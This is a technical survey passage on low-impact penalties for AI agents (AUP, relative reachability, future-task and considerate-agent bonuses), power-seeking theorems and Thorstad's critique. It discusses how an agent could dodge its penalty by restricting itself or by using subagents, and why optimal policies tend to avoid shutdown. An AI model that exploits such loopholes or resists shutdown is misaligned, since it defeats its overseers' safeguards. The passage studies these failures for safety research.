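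Both inaction baselines also need a sensible meaning for "doing nothing". In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent is driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment means a crash. Spilling coffee in the car incurs no penalty, because the crash would have spilled it too. AUP also rates ordinary driving as high-impact, because it penalises the absolute difference in abilities, and steering preserves nearly every ability that the crash would destroy. "Keep following the road" would be a better default, but such a default is hard to define without referring to the task.

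### Preferences that change over time

A further objection concerns time-inconsistency, which is when an agent would give up some reward to restrict what it can choose later. People do this when they lock away their cigarettes, but one would not expect it of a well-designed agent working alone in a predictable environment.

Suppose the factory robot has one auxiliary goal, which gives a reward of 1 when the robot first reaches the charger, and let γ be 0.9. The robot starts five steps from the charger, so its attainable utility for that goal is $0.9^5$, or about 0.59. Its task requires it to wait at a delivery point only two steps from the charger, where the attainable utility is $0.9^2 = 0.81$. Under either the starting-state or the inaction baseline, the robot is compared with one that never left its starting place, so it incurs a penalty of about 0.22λ at every step while it waits.

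If the robot can turn on a brake that delays any trip to the charger by three steps, the charger is effectively five steps away again with the brake on, and the penalty disappears. The robot would give up some reward to use this brake, even though it never meant to visit the charger. A similar trick can work with stepwise inaction, where the robot incurs one penalty for restricting itself and then avoids penalties on later steps.

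The forum post *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* concludes that being a reward-maximiser does not make an agent time-consistent in practice. One could object that AUP only adds a term to the reward, and that an agent maximising an ordinary reward in a Markov decision process has no incentive to overrule its later choices. If the designer includes the brake in the description of the state, the inconsistency formally disappears, and the robot just prefers states in which the brake is on. The post observes, however, that the two descriptions are almost equivalent.

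Changing the baseline does not help, because the problem comes from the deviation measure. Attainable utility depends on the best the agent could do, so the agent can alter the measurement by limiting itself, without changing the vases or machines around it. A measure based only on the condition of the vases and machines would not change when the agent limits itself. Subagents, which are separate systems that an agent builds to act for it, make this loophole more serious.

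### Worlds with the AI on and off

Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal is a measure of this kind, since it compares features of the world, not what the AI could achieve in it. Let $X$ be the event that the AI is switched on and $\neg X$ the event that it is not. The comparison only makes sense if $\neg X$ has some chance of happening, so they suggest sending the activation signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it.

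At the level of atoms the two worlds always differ. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe a world $w$ by a long list of measurements, $V_w$, and treat worlds with the same list as identical. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. For a very capable AI they think millions or billions of such variables would be necessary, so that it could not gain much power without disturbing some of them. One version of the impact measure is the largest difference in probability for any list:

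$$\text{impact} = \max_w \left|\,P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)\,\right|$$

If switching on the AI raises the probability of one list from 0.01 to 0.6, the impact is at least 0.59. The formula suits Armstrong and Levinstein's main worry, a powerful AI that forces the world into one chosen state. It is much worse at detecting damage that could take many forms. Suppose 1,000 lists are equally likely without the AI, and 1,000 different lists are equally likely with it. No list is possible in both cases, yet the largest difference for any single list, and so the measured impact, is only 0.001. With billions of variables, nearly every list is improbable to begin with. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that softer versions of the maximum could work. Adding up the differences over all lists would deal with this case.

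They also consider a large set of utility functions $\mathcal{U}$ and ask how much it matters to any of them whether the AI is on:

$$\text{impact} = \max_{u' \in\, \mathcal{U},\; \mathcal{S} \subset \mathcal{F}} \left|\,\mathbb{E}(u' \mid \mathcal{S}, X) - \mathbb{E}(u' \mid \mathcal{S}, \neg X)\,\right|$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is a large set of other facts about the world, and $\mathcal{S}$ is any selection from it. Like AUP, this approach uses many goals, but Armstrong and Levinstein measure how well the world is expected to turn out for each utility function, while AUP measures how well the agent could do if it set out to maximise each one. An AI that acquires a factory and leaves it idle may change the first quantity very little and the second a great deal.

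Their remaining suggestion is that low impact means being undetectable. A nineteenth-century Londoner who left no surviving trace, for example, probably had little impact. The formula gives the share of all future evidence that an ideal observer would need to tell whether the AI had ever run. As printed, this number rises as impact falls, so a designer would have to reverse it before subtracting it from a reward.

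### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues measure what an action makes harder to reach. Let $N_\pi(x;y)$ be the number of steps that an agent following policy $\pi$ needs to get from state $x$ to state $y$. The reachability of $y$ from $x$ is

$$\text{Reach}(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma_r$ can be 1, in which case a state's reachability is the highest probability of ever getting to it. With a smaller $\gamma_r$, distant states count as less reachable than near ones.

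An obvious penalty is the unreachability of the baseline state, $1 - \text{Reach}(s_t;s'_t)$. It takes its largest value, 1, as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so an agent that has broken one vase incurs no further penalty for breaking a hundred. Relative reachability instead averages the losses over all states:

$$\text{loss}(s) = \max\left(0,\; \text{Reach}(s'_t;s) - \text{Reach}(s_t;s)\right), \qquad d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_s \text{loss}(s)$$

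Here $n$ is the number of states. If $\gamma_r$ is 0.9 and an action increases the distance to some state from three steps to five, that state contributes $0.9^3 - 0.9^5$, or about 0.14, before averaging. If the action makes the state unreachable, the contribution is $0.9^3$, or about 0.73. Each additional broken vase makes more states unreachable, which increases the penalty.

Relative reachability is a special case of AUP. Each state has its own auxiliary reward function, which gives 1 when the agent reaches that state and 0 otherwise, and the agent can receive this reward only once per episode. The attainable utility for each function is then the reachability of its state. If the penalty counts only decreases, averages them and uses the same baseline as relative reachability, the two measures are the same. Krakovna and colleagues write both as a weighted sum of differences in value, where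 the designer chooses what has value, how much weight it gets and whether gains count.

The special case saves the designer from having to invent auxiliary goals, but the agent must work out reachability between all pairs of states. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of states, so a room with a million states has a trillion pairs. Krakovna and colleagues accept that the exact version is impractical beyond gridworlds and suggest using a set of representative states. Weighting all states equally is also questionable, since people care far more about some states than others. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the weights from human feedback.

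Empowerment, an older measure, expresses an agent's control over its surroundings as the amount of information that its actions can convey to future states. A penalty on lost empowerment might miss some damage, because an agent that lost access to one state and gained access to another could have the same empowerment as before. In Krakovna and colleagues' example, an agent replaces the sushi on the belt with a vase, which then breaks, but the agent's empowerment could stay the same.

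### Future tasks

In a 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues suggest that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. For example, an agent that has broken the vase cannot later put flowers in it. They try to derive a measure of impact from this reason.

At each step the agent imagines that its present task might end and a new one begin from the current state. The new task, number $i$, is to reach some goal state, and $F(i)$ is its probability. In the paper every state is equally likely to be the goal. If $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the agent needs to reach goal $i$ from state $s$, the value of the task is $V_i(s) = \mathbb{E}[\gamma^{N_i(s)}]$. The agent receives a bonus for keeping these values high:

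$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i(s)$$

The factor $D(s)$ is 1 when the current task is over and $1 - \gamma$ before that. The weight β sets how much future tasks matter, and the designer uses the largest value that still lets the agent finish its current task.

On its own, this bonus encourages interference. Reduce the sushi restaurant to two states, with the dish either on the belt or eaten. If the agent does nothing, the person eats the dish and it is gone for good. If the agent holds on to the dish, it can still bring about either state later. A short calculation shows that the agent prefers to hold on to the dish whenever

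$$F(\text{on belt}) > (1-\gamma)\,F(\text{eaten})$$

With γ at 0.99, the agent would prefer to let the person eat only if a future task requiring an eaten dish were more than 100 times as likely as one requiring the dish intact.

To remove the incentive, Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary reference agent. It follows the baseline policy from the start for as many steps as the real agent has taken, which brings it to some state $s'$. Both agents then attempt the same future task, and the bonus arrives only when both have reached the goal:

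$$V_i(s,s') = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\,N_i(s'))}\right]$$

In the restaurant, the reference agent does nothing and the person eats the sushi. The reference agent can then never complete a task that needs the sushi, so the real agent gets no bonus for such a task, even if it stops the person from eating the sushi. In a deterministic environment, where each action has only one possible outcome, the real agent can never do better than the reference agent. Following the baseline policy therefore always maximises the bonus, so the agent has no incentive to interfere, as defined above.

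In the deterministic case, the value of a future task is the smaller of $V_i(s)$ and $V_i(s')$. For the same goal, relative reachability with inaction from the outset would penalise the agent by $V_i(s') - \min(V_i(s), V_i(s'))$. The agent cannot influence $V_i(s')$, so the actions that reduce this penalty are exactly those that increase the bonus. Krakovna and colleagues thus derive nearly the same behaviour as relative reachability in a different way, and mainly add a reason for it and a checkable definition of interference.

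The exact method caused no interference and no side effects in the four environments where it could run. A second version used a neural network to estimate the values. In this version, the reference agent reduced interference in the sushi restaurant from 0.64 to 0.05 cases per episode. In a puzzle with three movable boxes, where the exact method ran out of memory, the network version still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without the bonus.

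### Counting the future reward of others

AUP, relative reachability and the future-task bonus all measure impact by what the agent itself can still do. This can mislead when the agent's abilities differ from people's. If a strong robot leaves a heavy box on a high shelf, these measures might show no impact because the robot can lift the box down again, even though no worker in the building can.

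Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, measure what happens to others instead. Their agent acts first, and when it has finished, others act in the environment it has left behind. It does not know exactly what they want, so it has a set of possible value functions $V$, each with a probability $P(V)$. Its reward during the task is $\alpha_1$ times its own reward. On the last step, which ends in state $s'$, it also receives

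$$\gamma\,\alpha_2\,F(s')$$

where $F$ scores the final state for the others. The paper calls $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ caring coefficients. With $\alpha_2$ at 0 the agent ignores everyone else, and with $\alpha_1$ at 0 it ignores its own task. There are three versions of $F$:

$$F(s') = \sum_V P(V)\,V(s') \qquad \text{(expected value)}$$

$$F(s') = \min_{V:\,P(V)>0} V(s') \qquad \text{(worst case)}$$

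$$F(s') = \sum_V P(V)\,\min\left(V(s'),\,V(s_0)\right) \qquad \text{(negative change only)}$$

The expected-value and worst-case versions go beyond limiting side effects because they also reward the agent for helping. The negative-change version caps each value at its level in the starting state $s_0$, so an improvement earns nothing extra. Even so, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues (2021) warn in an earlier preprint of the paper that an agent might cause harm and then do just enough good to make up for it. The cap applies to each value function as a whole, so it does not stop the agent from ruining one thing a person values and improving another. Because this version compares outcomes with the starting state, it should also encourage the agent to interfere wherever things would otherwise get worse for others.

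In their main experiments, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues had agents share a kitchen. In one scenario, an agent that ignored the others left the fridge open and ruined the remaining ingredients, so the next agent could not make its salad. The considerate agent avoided this, as did an agent that planned as if it would carry out the next agent's task with its own abilities, as in the future-task method. In two other scenarios, the agents had different abilities, and an agent could prevent more harm by considering the others' real abilities than by assuming they matched its own.

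For simplicity, however, the acting agent in most of these experiments knew exactly what the next agent valued. In a real kitchen it would have to learn this, and impact measures are attractive mainly because they are meant to work without such knowledge. The agent also receives the bonus only at the end, so it might avoid finishing if it expected a bad score. The paper proves that the agent will finish if every step carries a penalty, future rewards are not discounted and at least one policy is certain to finish.

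### One crate under each measure

A room that Krakovna and colleagues took from an existing set of safety tests shows how far the measures disagree. A crate blocks a corridor, and the robot has to move it to get past but can only push it, not pull it. Pushing the crate down is quicker but wedges it in a corner permanently. Pushing it to the right takes slightly longer and is also irreversible, strictly speaking, because the robot can push it back but then ends up on the other side of it.

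The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the room has 20 possible states, counting the positions of both crate and robot, and the robot can reach all of them before it touches the crate. After a push to the right it can still reach 18, but after wedging the crate it can reach only 5. There is no discounting. Nothing else in the room moves, so the three baselines agree about the first push. AUP has two auxiliary goals, each worth 1: bringing the crate to the loading bay and reaching the charger. The next worker also wants the crate at the loading bay. This is worth 10 to that worker now, 9 after a push to the right, and nothing once the crate is wedged.

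| Measure | Pushed to the right | Wedged in the corner |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability of the baseline state | 1 | 1 |
| Relative reachability | 2/20 = 0.10 | 15/20 = 0.75 |
| AUP, average over two goals | 0 | 0.5 |
| AI on or off, crate's position on the list | 1 | 1 |
| Future tasks, share of the bonus lost | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Considerate agent, value lost by the next worker | 1 | 10 |

Only the comparison within each row matters, because every measure needs its own penalty weight. The unreachability penalty gives the robot no reason to take the longer route, and in the experiments agents with this penalty wedged the crate whichever of the three baselines was used. Agents with relative reachability or attainable utility penalties pushed it to the right.

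The comparison of worlds also fails to distinguish the two pushes. If the list of measurements includes the crate's position, any move changes that measurement completely. If the list leaves the crate out, as a list of stock prices and air pressures would, both pushes score 0. Armstrong and Levinstein meant to stop an AI from taking over the world, so their measure was unlikely to protect a single crate. It could distinguish the pushes if the list included a variable such as the number of crates the workers ship that month.

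Without the loading-bay goal, AUP would also fail to penalise wedging the crate, as in the earlier box example. The considerate agent's score depends on the worker. If the worker has a forklift that can free the crate, the loss from wedging it might be only 2. If the worker never uses the crate and only wants a clear corridor, the corner may be the best place for it.

### A baseline for judging performance

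All of these baselines belong to a penalty that the agent tries to reduce. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, use a similar comparison for a different purpose. Their baseline value is the total discounted reward that people can expect if nobody deploys the agent:

$$V^{\varnothing} = \mathbb{E}\left[r^*_\gamma(H^{\varnothing})\right]$$

Here $H^{\varnothing}$ is the course of events without the agent, and $r^*_\gamma$ adds up the true reward along it. An agent whose performance falls below this value has made things worse than they would have been without it.

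A robot that knocks over a vase may leave people below the baseline value, but hardly anyone would call this catastrophic. Marklund and colleagues therefore add a second reference point, the orthogonal value, which is what people can expect from a very simple course of events that has nothing to do with their preferences. It is usually far below the baseline value, because people have spent a long time arranging the world to suit themselves. An outcome's grade is how far it falls from the baseline value towards the orthogonal value. If the baseline value is 100 and the orthogonal value is 0, a robot that leaves people with 98 has undone 2% of the benefit, and one that leaves them with 10 has undone 90%.

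The no-agent world resembles the inaction baseline, but scores based on them can rank the same actions in opposite orders. A robot that repairs a broken machine has a large impact according to AUP and may perform well above the baseline value. A robot that throws away the photograph above a workbench may have almost no impact on its auxiliary goals and still perform below the baseline value. Marklund and colleagues' definition separates these cases because it uses the true reward to score what happens with and without the agent. An agent could not use this definition as its penalty, because the designers turned to impact measures when they could not write that reward down.

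## What has been proved about the penalty

Nobody can write down the true reward, so most proofs about AUP don't use it. They concern whether an agent can learn the penalty, how large the penalty can be for a given kind of action, and how far a designer can weaken it before the agent does something terrible. Other theorems, about power, bear on why an agent might cause a catastrophe.

### Convergence and rescaling

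Turner and colleagues prove that the AUP reward, which changes while the agent learns, eventually converges, and that the agent's Q-values for it converge too. Suppose there are $n$ auxiliary rewards and every auxiliary estimate is within $\varepsilon/2n$ of its final value. The penalty adds up $n$ differences between two estimates, so it is within $\varepsilon$ of its final value. If the scale converges to a positive number, the ratio of penalty to scale converges, and so does the AUP reward. Once the AUP reward is within $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/2$ of its final value on every step, the resulting error in the Q-values is at most $\varepsilon/2$. Q-learning eventually brings the remaining error below $\varepsilon/2$, so the total error falls below $\varepsilon$.

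The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions and a γ below 1. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often while gradually phasing out random exploration. The learning rate α must shrink slowly enough that its sum over time is infinite but fast enough that the sum of its squares is finite. Turner and colleagues' experiments did not meet these conditions, because they kept α at 1 and ended training with 20% random exploration. This probably did little harm in small deterministic gridworlds, where trying an action once in a state is enough to learn its effect there. The proof applies to tables with one entry for each state and action and does not extend to neural networks.

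The theorem does not show that the agent is safe. It holds even when λ = 0, where the agent is an ordinary Q-learner and converges on walking through the paint cans. It also holds when the auxiliary set contains only the charging goal, where the robot converges on wedging the box.

A related result covers the changes of units discussed earlier. If the designer replaces every auxiliary reward $R_i$ with $cR_i + b$, where $c$ is positive, the penalty becomes $c$ times as large. If the scale is the penalty for some mild action, it changes by the same factor, so the AUP reward stays the same. But $c$ must be the same for every auxiliary reward, so the result does not help if the designer writes one of them in much larger units than the rest.

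Adding a constant to the primary reward also leaves the best policy unchanged, but only if the agent receives the constant on every step forever. If the task ends when the robot delivers its widget, a constant of 0.1 per step would reward the robot for delaying delivery. With γ at 0.996, never delivering the widget would be worth 25, compared with a reward of 1 for delivering it.

### Why reversible actions cost little

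Let the auxiliary rewards lie between 0 and 1, and suppose that the agent can certainly get from state $s$ to state $s'$ within $k$ steps. One thing it can do from $s$ is to go to $s'$ and then act as well as possible. It earns at least 0 on the way, and the trip discounts everything afterwards by at most $\gamma^k$. Its attainable utility at $s$ is therefore at least $\gamma^k V(s')$, which gives

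$$V(s') - V(s) \;\le\; (1-\gamma^k)\,V(s') \;\le\; \frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}$$

The last step of the argument holds because no attainable utility exceeds $1/(1-\gamma)$, the value of earning 1 on every time step forever. If the agent can also get from $s'$ to $s$ within $k$ time steps, the same argument works in the other direction, and the two attainable utilities differ by at most $(1-\gamma^k)/(1-\gamma)$.

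With γ = 0.97 and k = 5, this limit is about 4.7, while the largest possible attainable utility is 33.3. If the robot can get between the state after an action and the state after doing nothing within five steps in either direction, no auxiliary goal can add more than about 4.7 to the penalty. An action that permanently closes off a state could add about seven times as much. This is why an AUP agent can walk around and move things it could easily put back. Turner and colleagues rely on the same property in their work on larger environments.

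Reversible actions are guaranteed a small penalty only if the discount factor γ is close to 1. With γ at 0.996, the five-step limit is about 2% of the largest possible attainable utility. With γ at 0.5, it is about 97%, so even an easily reversible action could have a penalty close to the maximum. The limit also grows with the number of steps between states. At γ = 0.97, the attainable utilities of two states twenty steps apart can differ by about 15, so a long series of reversible steps with small penalties can add up to a large change.

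Half of the argument is useful on its own. If the agent can always return to its starting state within $k$ steps, its ability to pursue the true reward can have fallen by at most the same amount, provided that this reward also lies between 0 and 1. This holds even if nobody knows what the true reward is. However, Turner and colleagues note that the agent often cannot return to its starting state, because many tasks involve irreversible steps.

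These results all give upper bounds on the penalty. A safety guarantee would need a lower bound, showing that harmful irreversible actions always have a large penalty. The example of the robot with only a charging goal shows that no such bound can hold for every auxiliary set.

### How far to lower the penalty weight

Turner has proved a condition under which a designer who starts with a high λ and lowers it slowly reaches a useful plan before a catastrophic one. In the theorem, the agent chooses from finitely many whole plans. Each plan has a utility $u$ between 0 and 1, which is its total primary reward, and an impact $I$, which is its total discounted penalty before multiplication by λ. The agent picks the plan with the largest $u - \lambda I$. One of the plans is to do nothing, which has an impact of 0.

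Suppose that every catastrophic plan has an impact of at least $I_{\text{cat}}$. Let $u_{\text{low}}$ and $u_{\text{high}}$ be the utilities of the worst and best plans that the designer would consider useful. Leave out any plan that another plan beats on utility without having more impact, and suppose that the remaining useful plans have an impact of at most $I_{\text{use}}$. The condition is

$$\frac{I_{\text{cat}}}{I_{\text{use}}} \;\ge\; \frac{m}{u_{\text{high}} - u_{\text{low}}}$$

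where $m$ is greater than 1 and measures the margin for error. (Turner writes it as 1 + α.)

A catastrophic plan scores at most $1 - \lambda I_{\text{cat}}$, which is negative when λ is above $1/I_{\text{cat}}$, and the agent can always score at least 0 by doing nothing. The best useful plan scores at least $u_{\text{high}} - \lambda I_{\text{use}}$. When λ is below $(u_{\text{high}} - u_{\text{low}})/I_{\text{use}}$, this is more than $u_{\text{low}}$, so the agent won't choose a plan with a utility below $u_{\text{low}}$. The condition makes this upper bound on λ at least $m$ times the lower bound. For any λ between the two bounds, the agent does something useful and avoids catastrophe.

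In Turner's example, catastrophes have at least ten times the impact of useful plans, and the best and worst useful plans differ by 0.3 in utility, so the margin $m$ is 3. If useful plans have an impact of at most 1, the agent does something useful by the time λ falls to 0.3, and no catastrophe can score highest until λ falls to 0.1. A designer who halves λ at each step cannot skip the range between these two values, but one who cuts it to a tenth can.

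The factory robot example shows how much the condition depends on what the penalty includes. Carrying the box aside had a penalty of 0.4/24, or about 0.017, and wedging it had a penalty of 0.375, which is 22.5 times as large. If wedging counts as the catastrophe and any plan worth at least 0.5 counts as useful, the condition holds comfortably, because carrying the box is worth 0.984 and $m$ is therefore 22.5 × 0.484, or about 10.9. But if the delivery ends the episode, it adds almost 1 to both penalties, as explained earlier, raising them to about 1.00 and 1.37. Then $m$ falls to about 0.66 and the condition fails. Lowering λ slowly would still work, as the earlier example showed, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

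The theorem assumes that catastrophes have much more impact than useful plans, which is the property an impact measure most needs and the hardest to establish. The margin is relative, so the designer cannot use it to choose a safe starting value of λ. Turner suggests setting the first value by a trivial unit of impact, such as the single paperclip mentioned earlier. The designer must also know when to stop lowering λ, because as it approaches 0 the agent chooses the plan with the highest utility, even if that plan is catastrophic.

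### Power and the catastrophic convergence conjecture

Why would catastrophes have a large impact on an agent's abilities? One answer is that an agent would cause most of them by gaining power. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as an agent's average ability to achieve a range of goals. If $V_R(s)$ is the attainable utility of state $s$ under reward function $R$, then

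$$\text{Power}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\left[V_R(s) - R(s)\right]$$

The average is over some distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent cannot control the state it is already in, and the fraction in front keeps the result bounded as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is permanently off stays in one state, whose reward averages 1/2, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states will choose the one with the higher reward. The larger of two such numbers averages 2/3, so this agent's power is 2/3.

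These numbers depend on the distribution. If the only possible reward function gave 1 for being off, the off state would have the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore ask what holds for most ways of assigning the same rewards to different states. For example, a robot that maximises its average reward per step might be able to settle in one of three states: off, at the charger or at the loading bay. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these states in six ways, and being off gets the 3 in two of them. In the other four, the best policy avoids shutdown. With a thousand such states, being off would have the highest reward in one in a thousand of the assignments.

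The general theorems compare a smaller set of options with a larger one. Suppose the states can be relabelled so that everything the agent could do in the smaller set has a counterpart in the larger. Then any reward function that favours the smaller set has a relabelled version that favours the larger, so at least half of the relabelled versions favour the larger set or are indifferent. The theorems cover only optimal policies in finite Markov decision processes that the agent can observe completely. The result about shutdown also assumes that the agent maximises its average reward and ignores anything temporary. Turner and colleagues give an example where seeking power is a detour for most reward functions, so the tendency to seek power is not universal.

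The results suggest that an optimal agent crossing a room would tend not to break a vase straight away, because breaking it would leave the agent with fewer options. This holds for most reward functions, but it doesn't prevent the damage in the factory example, where a reward for delivering widgets makes spilling the paint optimal. Most relabelled versions of that reward would distinguish a clean floor from a painted one, but the version a designer is likely to write does not.

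Turner's catastrophic convergence conjecture is unproved and goes further than any of these theorems. According to it, goals at odds with people's own tend to have optimal policies that cause catastrophe because of incentives to seek power. Turner and colleagues say they do not yet formally understand when, or why, agents that seek power tend to take it from others.

If the conjecture is true, an agent whose penalty for gaining power outweighs the benefit has no incentive to cause most catastrophes, even if its goal is wrong. This is the strongest theoretical argument that AUP could guard against catastrophes as well as minor side effects such as broken vases. It is also why Turner later revised the penalty to target the agent's gains in power.

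The original penalty already has a mathematical connection with power. Suppose the designer draws many auxiliary rewards at random, in such a way that every state has the same average reward. If $s_a$ and $s_\varnothing$ are the states that follow from acting and from doing nothing, the definitions give, apart from sampling error,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\,Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\right| \;\ge\; \frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma}\,\left|\,\text{Power}(s_a)-\text{Power}(s_\varnothing)\,\right|$$

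This holds because an average of absolute differences is never smaller than the absolute value of the average difference. If γ is 0.9, an agent that avoids being switched off and can still settle in either of two states raises its power from 1/2 to 2/3, so its average penalty is at least 8.1 × 1/6 = 1.35.

An action can incur a penalty without changing the agent's power. One that lowers the value the agent can attain by 5 on half of its auxiliary goals and raises it by 5 on the other half has an average penalty of 5 but leaves power unchanged. The penalty therefore discourages many changes that have nothing to do with power, and it discourages gains in power only relative to doing nothing on that step. Reversible steps change power only slightly. For rewards between 0 and 1, Turner and colleagues prove that two states differ in power by at most 1 − γ if the agent can move between them in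 one step in either direction.

### Thorstad's objections

The inference holds only if agents would otherwise seek enough power to cause a catastrophe. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the theorems do not establish this. They show a tendency to keep options open and avoid shutdown, but an agent can value its options, as people do, without wanting to disempower everyone else to preserve them. Thorstad cites work by Dmitri Gallow suggesting that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options, for example by leaving it fewer others to interact with. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, but Thorstad replies that this needs a separate argument.

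He also objects to counting reward functions as if nobody had chosen them. Somebody who meets an old lady could help her, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most ways of reassigning the moral values of these four acts would make one of the last three the best choice, but this gives no reason to expect a person with even moderate morals to harm her. Similarly, the number of reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown is weak evidence about how an agent will behave if its designers deliberately chose its reward, or if it understands why disempowering people would be wrong.

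To test the counting argument, Thorstad replaces the single off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave but can move between freely. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. If the agent would go, its designers have an easy way to make it harmless. But a sophisticated agent might see that the dream states are much alike and treat Dreamland as another form of shutdown. In that case, the number of states no longer determines where the agent goes, and the original argument about shutdown loses its basis.

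The example is also a problem for AUP. Random auxiliary rewards would give each dream state its own value, so entering Dreamland could count as a large gain in ability even though the agent could no longer affect anything outside it. Both the theorems and the penalty depend on which states receive different rewards under the chosen reward functions.

Thorstad also objects that arguments of this kind assume agents are clever enough to overpower humanity but model them with simple reinforcement learning, which cannot represent reasons against doing so. Turner doubts that reward is a trained system's goal.

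Turner and colleagues anticipated part of the objection about designers, acknowledging that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They reply that it may still be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad would accept this as a hypothesis but ask for evidence, which seems right if the question is how likely a catastrophe is. The objection has less force against AUP as a precaution, since the method is meant for cases where the designers have already got the reward wrong. But a penalty on power removes an agent's motive for causing a catastrophe only if the agent would cause it to gain power. A robot that poisons a water supply because that is the cheapest way to dispose of a solvent may gain no power by doing so.

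### Low impact as one of five priorities

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi studies a single-round game between a human and an AI assistant. The assistant can carry out a task action at once and disable its off-switch, wait for the human to approve the action, or switch itself off. It also sends the human a message. The assistant maximises a weighted sum of five utilities, listed here from the largest weight, $w_1$, to the smallest, $w_5$: deferring to the human, preserving access to the off-switch, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing the task.

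The low-impact utility is

$$U_4 = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{b}[u_i] - \mathbb{E}_{b'}[u_i]\,\right|$$

Here $u_1$ to $u_k$ are auxiliary rewards between 0 and 1, $b$ is the assistant's belief about the current state of the world, and $b'$ is its belief about the state after the step. Unlike AUP, this formula compares expected auxiliary rewards instead of Q-values. If no box is on the shelf before or after the robot wedges its box in a corner, the shelf reward is 0 both times and adds nothing to the penalty, even though the robot can never stack that box again. The formula detects a lost ability only if one of the auxiliary rewards already measures it, such as a reward for having a working off-switch. Doing nothing is also defined as leaving the world unchanged, so changes that other people or processes cause can count as impact.

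Nayebi proves that the best policy always waits for approval, but the low-impact term does none of this work. The proof requires

$$w_1 > w_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}w_4 + Bw_5, \qquad w_3 > \tfrac{1}{2}w_4 + Bw_5$$

where $B$ is the largest size the task utility can have. In both conditions, low impact is something that a higher priority has to outweigh. The first condition ensures that the assistant waits, and the second that it tells the truth. Low impact matters only after that, when it makes the assistant choose the truthful message with the least impact. For this, the proof requires

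$$w_4 > \frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\,w_5$$

The paper describes $c_{\min}$ as the smallest negative value of $U_4$, but the argument works only if $c_{\min}$ is the non-zero value closest to 0. If $B$ and $w_5$ are both 1 and the possible penalties are 0.1 and 1, then $w_4$ must exceed 20. A weight of 3 would prevent the larger penalty, but the smaller one would be only 0.3 after weighting, and the assistant might accept that for a task gain of up to 2.

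The proof also assumes that some truthful message brings the penalty down to 0. That is impossible if everything the human might do in response changes an auxiliary reward. If only approval changes one, the assistant scores better on low impact when the human refuses. Because low impact outranks the task, the assistant then has a reason to choose truthful messages that make refusal more likely. The proof works for almost any set of auxiliary rewards, so it cannot show that a low penalty means little harm.

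A second theorem allows for errors in the learned utilities and in planning. If ε is the combined error, the probability that the assistant incurs any impact penalty is at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{|c_{\min}|\,w_4 - 2Bw_5}$$

A larger $w_4$ lowers this limit, but it weakens the guarantees for waiting and truthfulness unless the designer raises their weights too.

Over many rounds, the low-impact term imposes the strictest condition in the proof. Its margin, the denominator above, must exceed $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest possible total reward in a round. Nayebi states that suitable weights exist only when γ is below 1/3 at best, and that larger values require clipping the rewards. The paper does not derive the guarantee for clipped rewards.

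The condition requires γ to be even lower than 1/3. The total reward includes the three higher weights, each larger than $w_4$, so it is more than $4w_4$, while the margin is at most $w_4$. The condition therefore requires $8\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ to be below 1, so γ must be below 1/9. Turner and colleagues used a γ of 0.996 in their gridworlds.

If the learned utilities and the planning have no errors, the probability of failure is zero over any number of rounds. Otherwise, the upper limit on that probability grows quickly with the number of rounds, because an error $t$ rounds from now counts $\gamma^{-t}$ times as much as an error now. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and ten rounds, the limit contains a factor of about 1.1 billion, so it is informative only if the learned utilities and the planning are almost perfect.

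## Counterexamples: when the penalty misses the impact

AUP measures what one agent could achieve. Some large changes don't affect this measure, because another system causes them or because they harm people who rely on things the agent never uses. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong (2020) used the first case to object to the definition itself.

### A second system near the button

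Armstrong's example is a gridworld with two buttons. The primary reward is 1 the first time any robot stands on the blue button, and the single auxiliary reward is 1 the first time any robot stands on the red one. The robot starts eight steps from the red button. If γ is 0.9, its attainable utility for the auxiliary reward is $0.9^8$, or about 0.43. If it walks to a square three steps from the red button, this rises to $0.9^3$, or about 0.73. The rise of 0.30 counts as a gain in ability and incurs a penalty, even if the robot has no use for the red button. AUP's stepwise comparison spreads the penalty over the five steps, but the total is still 0.30.

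Suppose instead that a subagent built by the robot makes the same move. The calculation is based on the first robot dropping its task and heading for the red button, which is still eight steps away from it. As long as the subagent would neither press the button first nor get in the way, its position does not affect the result.

| Situation | Robot's attainable utility | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Robot stays eight steps away | 0.43 | 0 |
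| Robot walks to three steps away | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Independent subagent walks to three steps away | 0.43 | 0 |
| Obedient subagent walks to three steps away | 0.73 | 0.30 |

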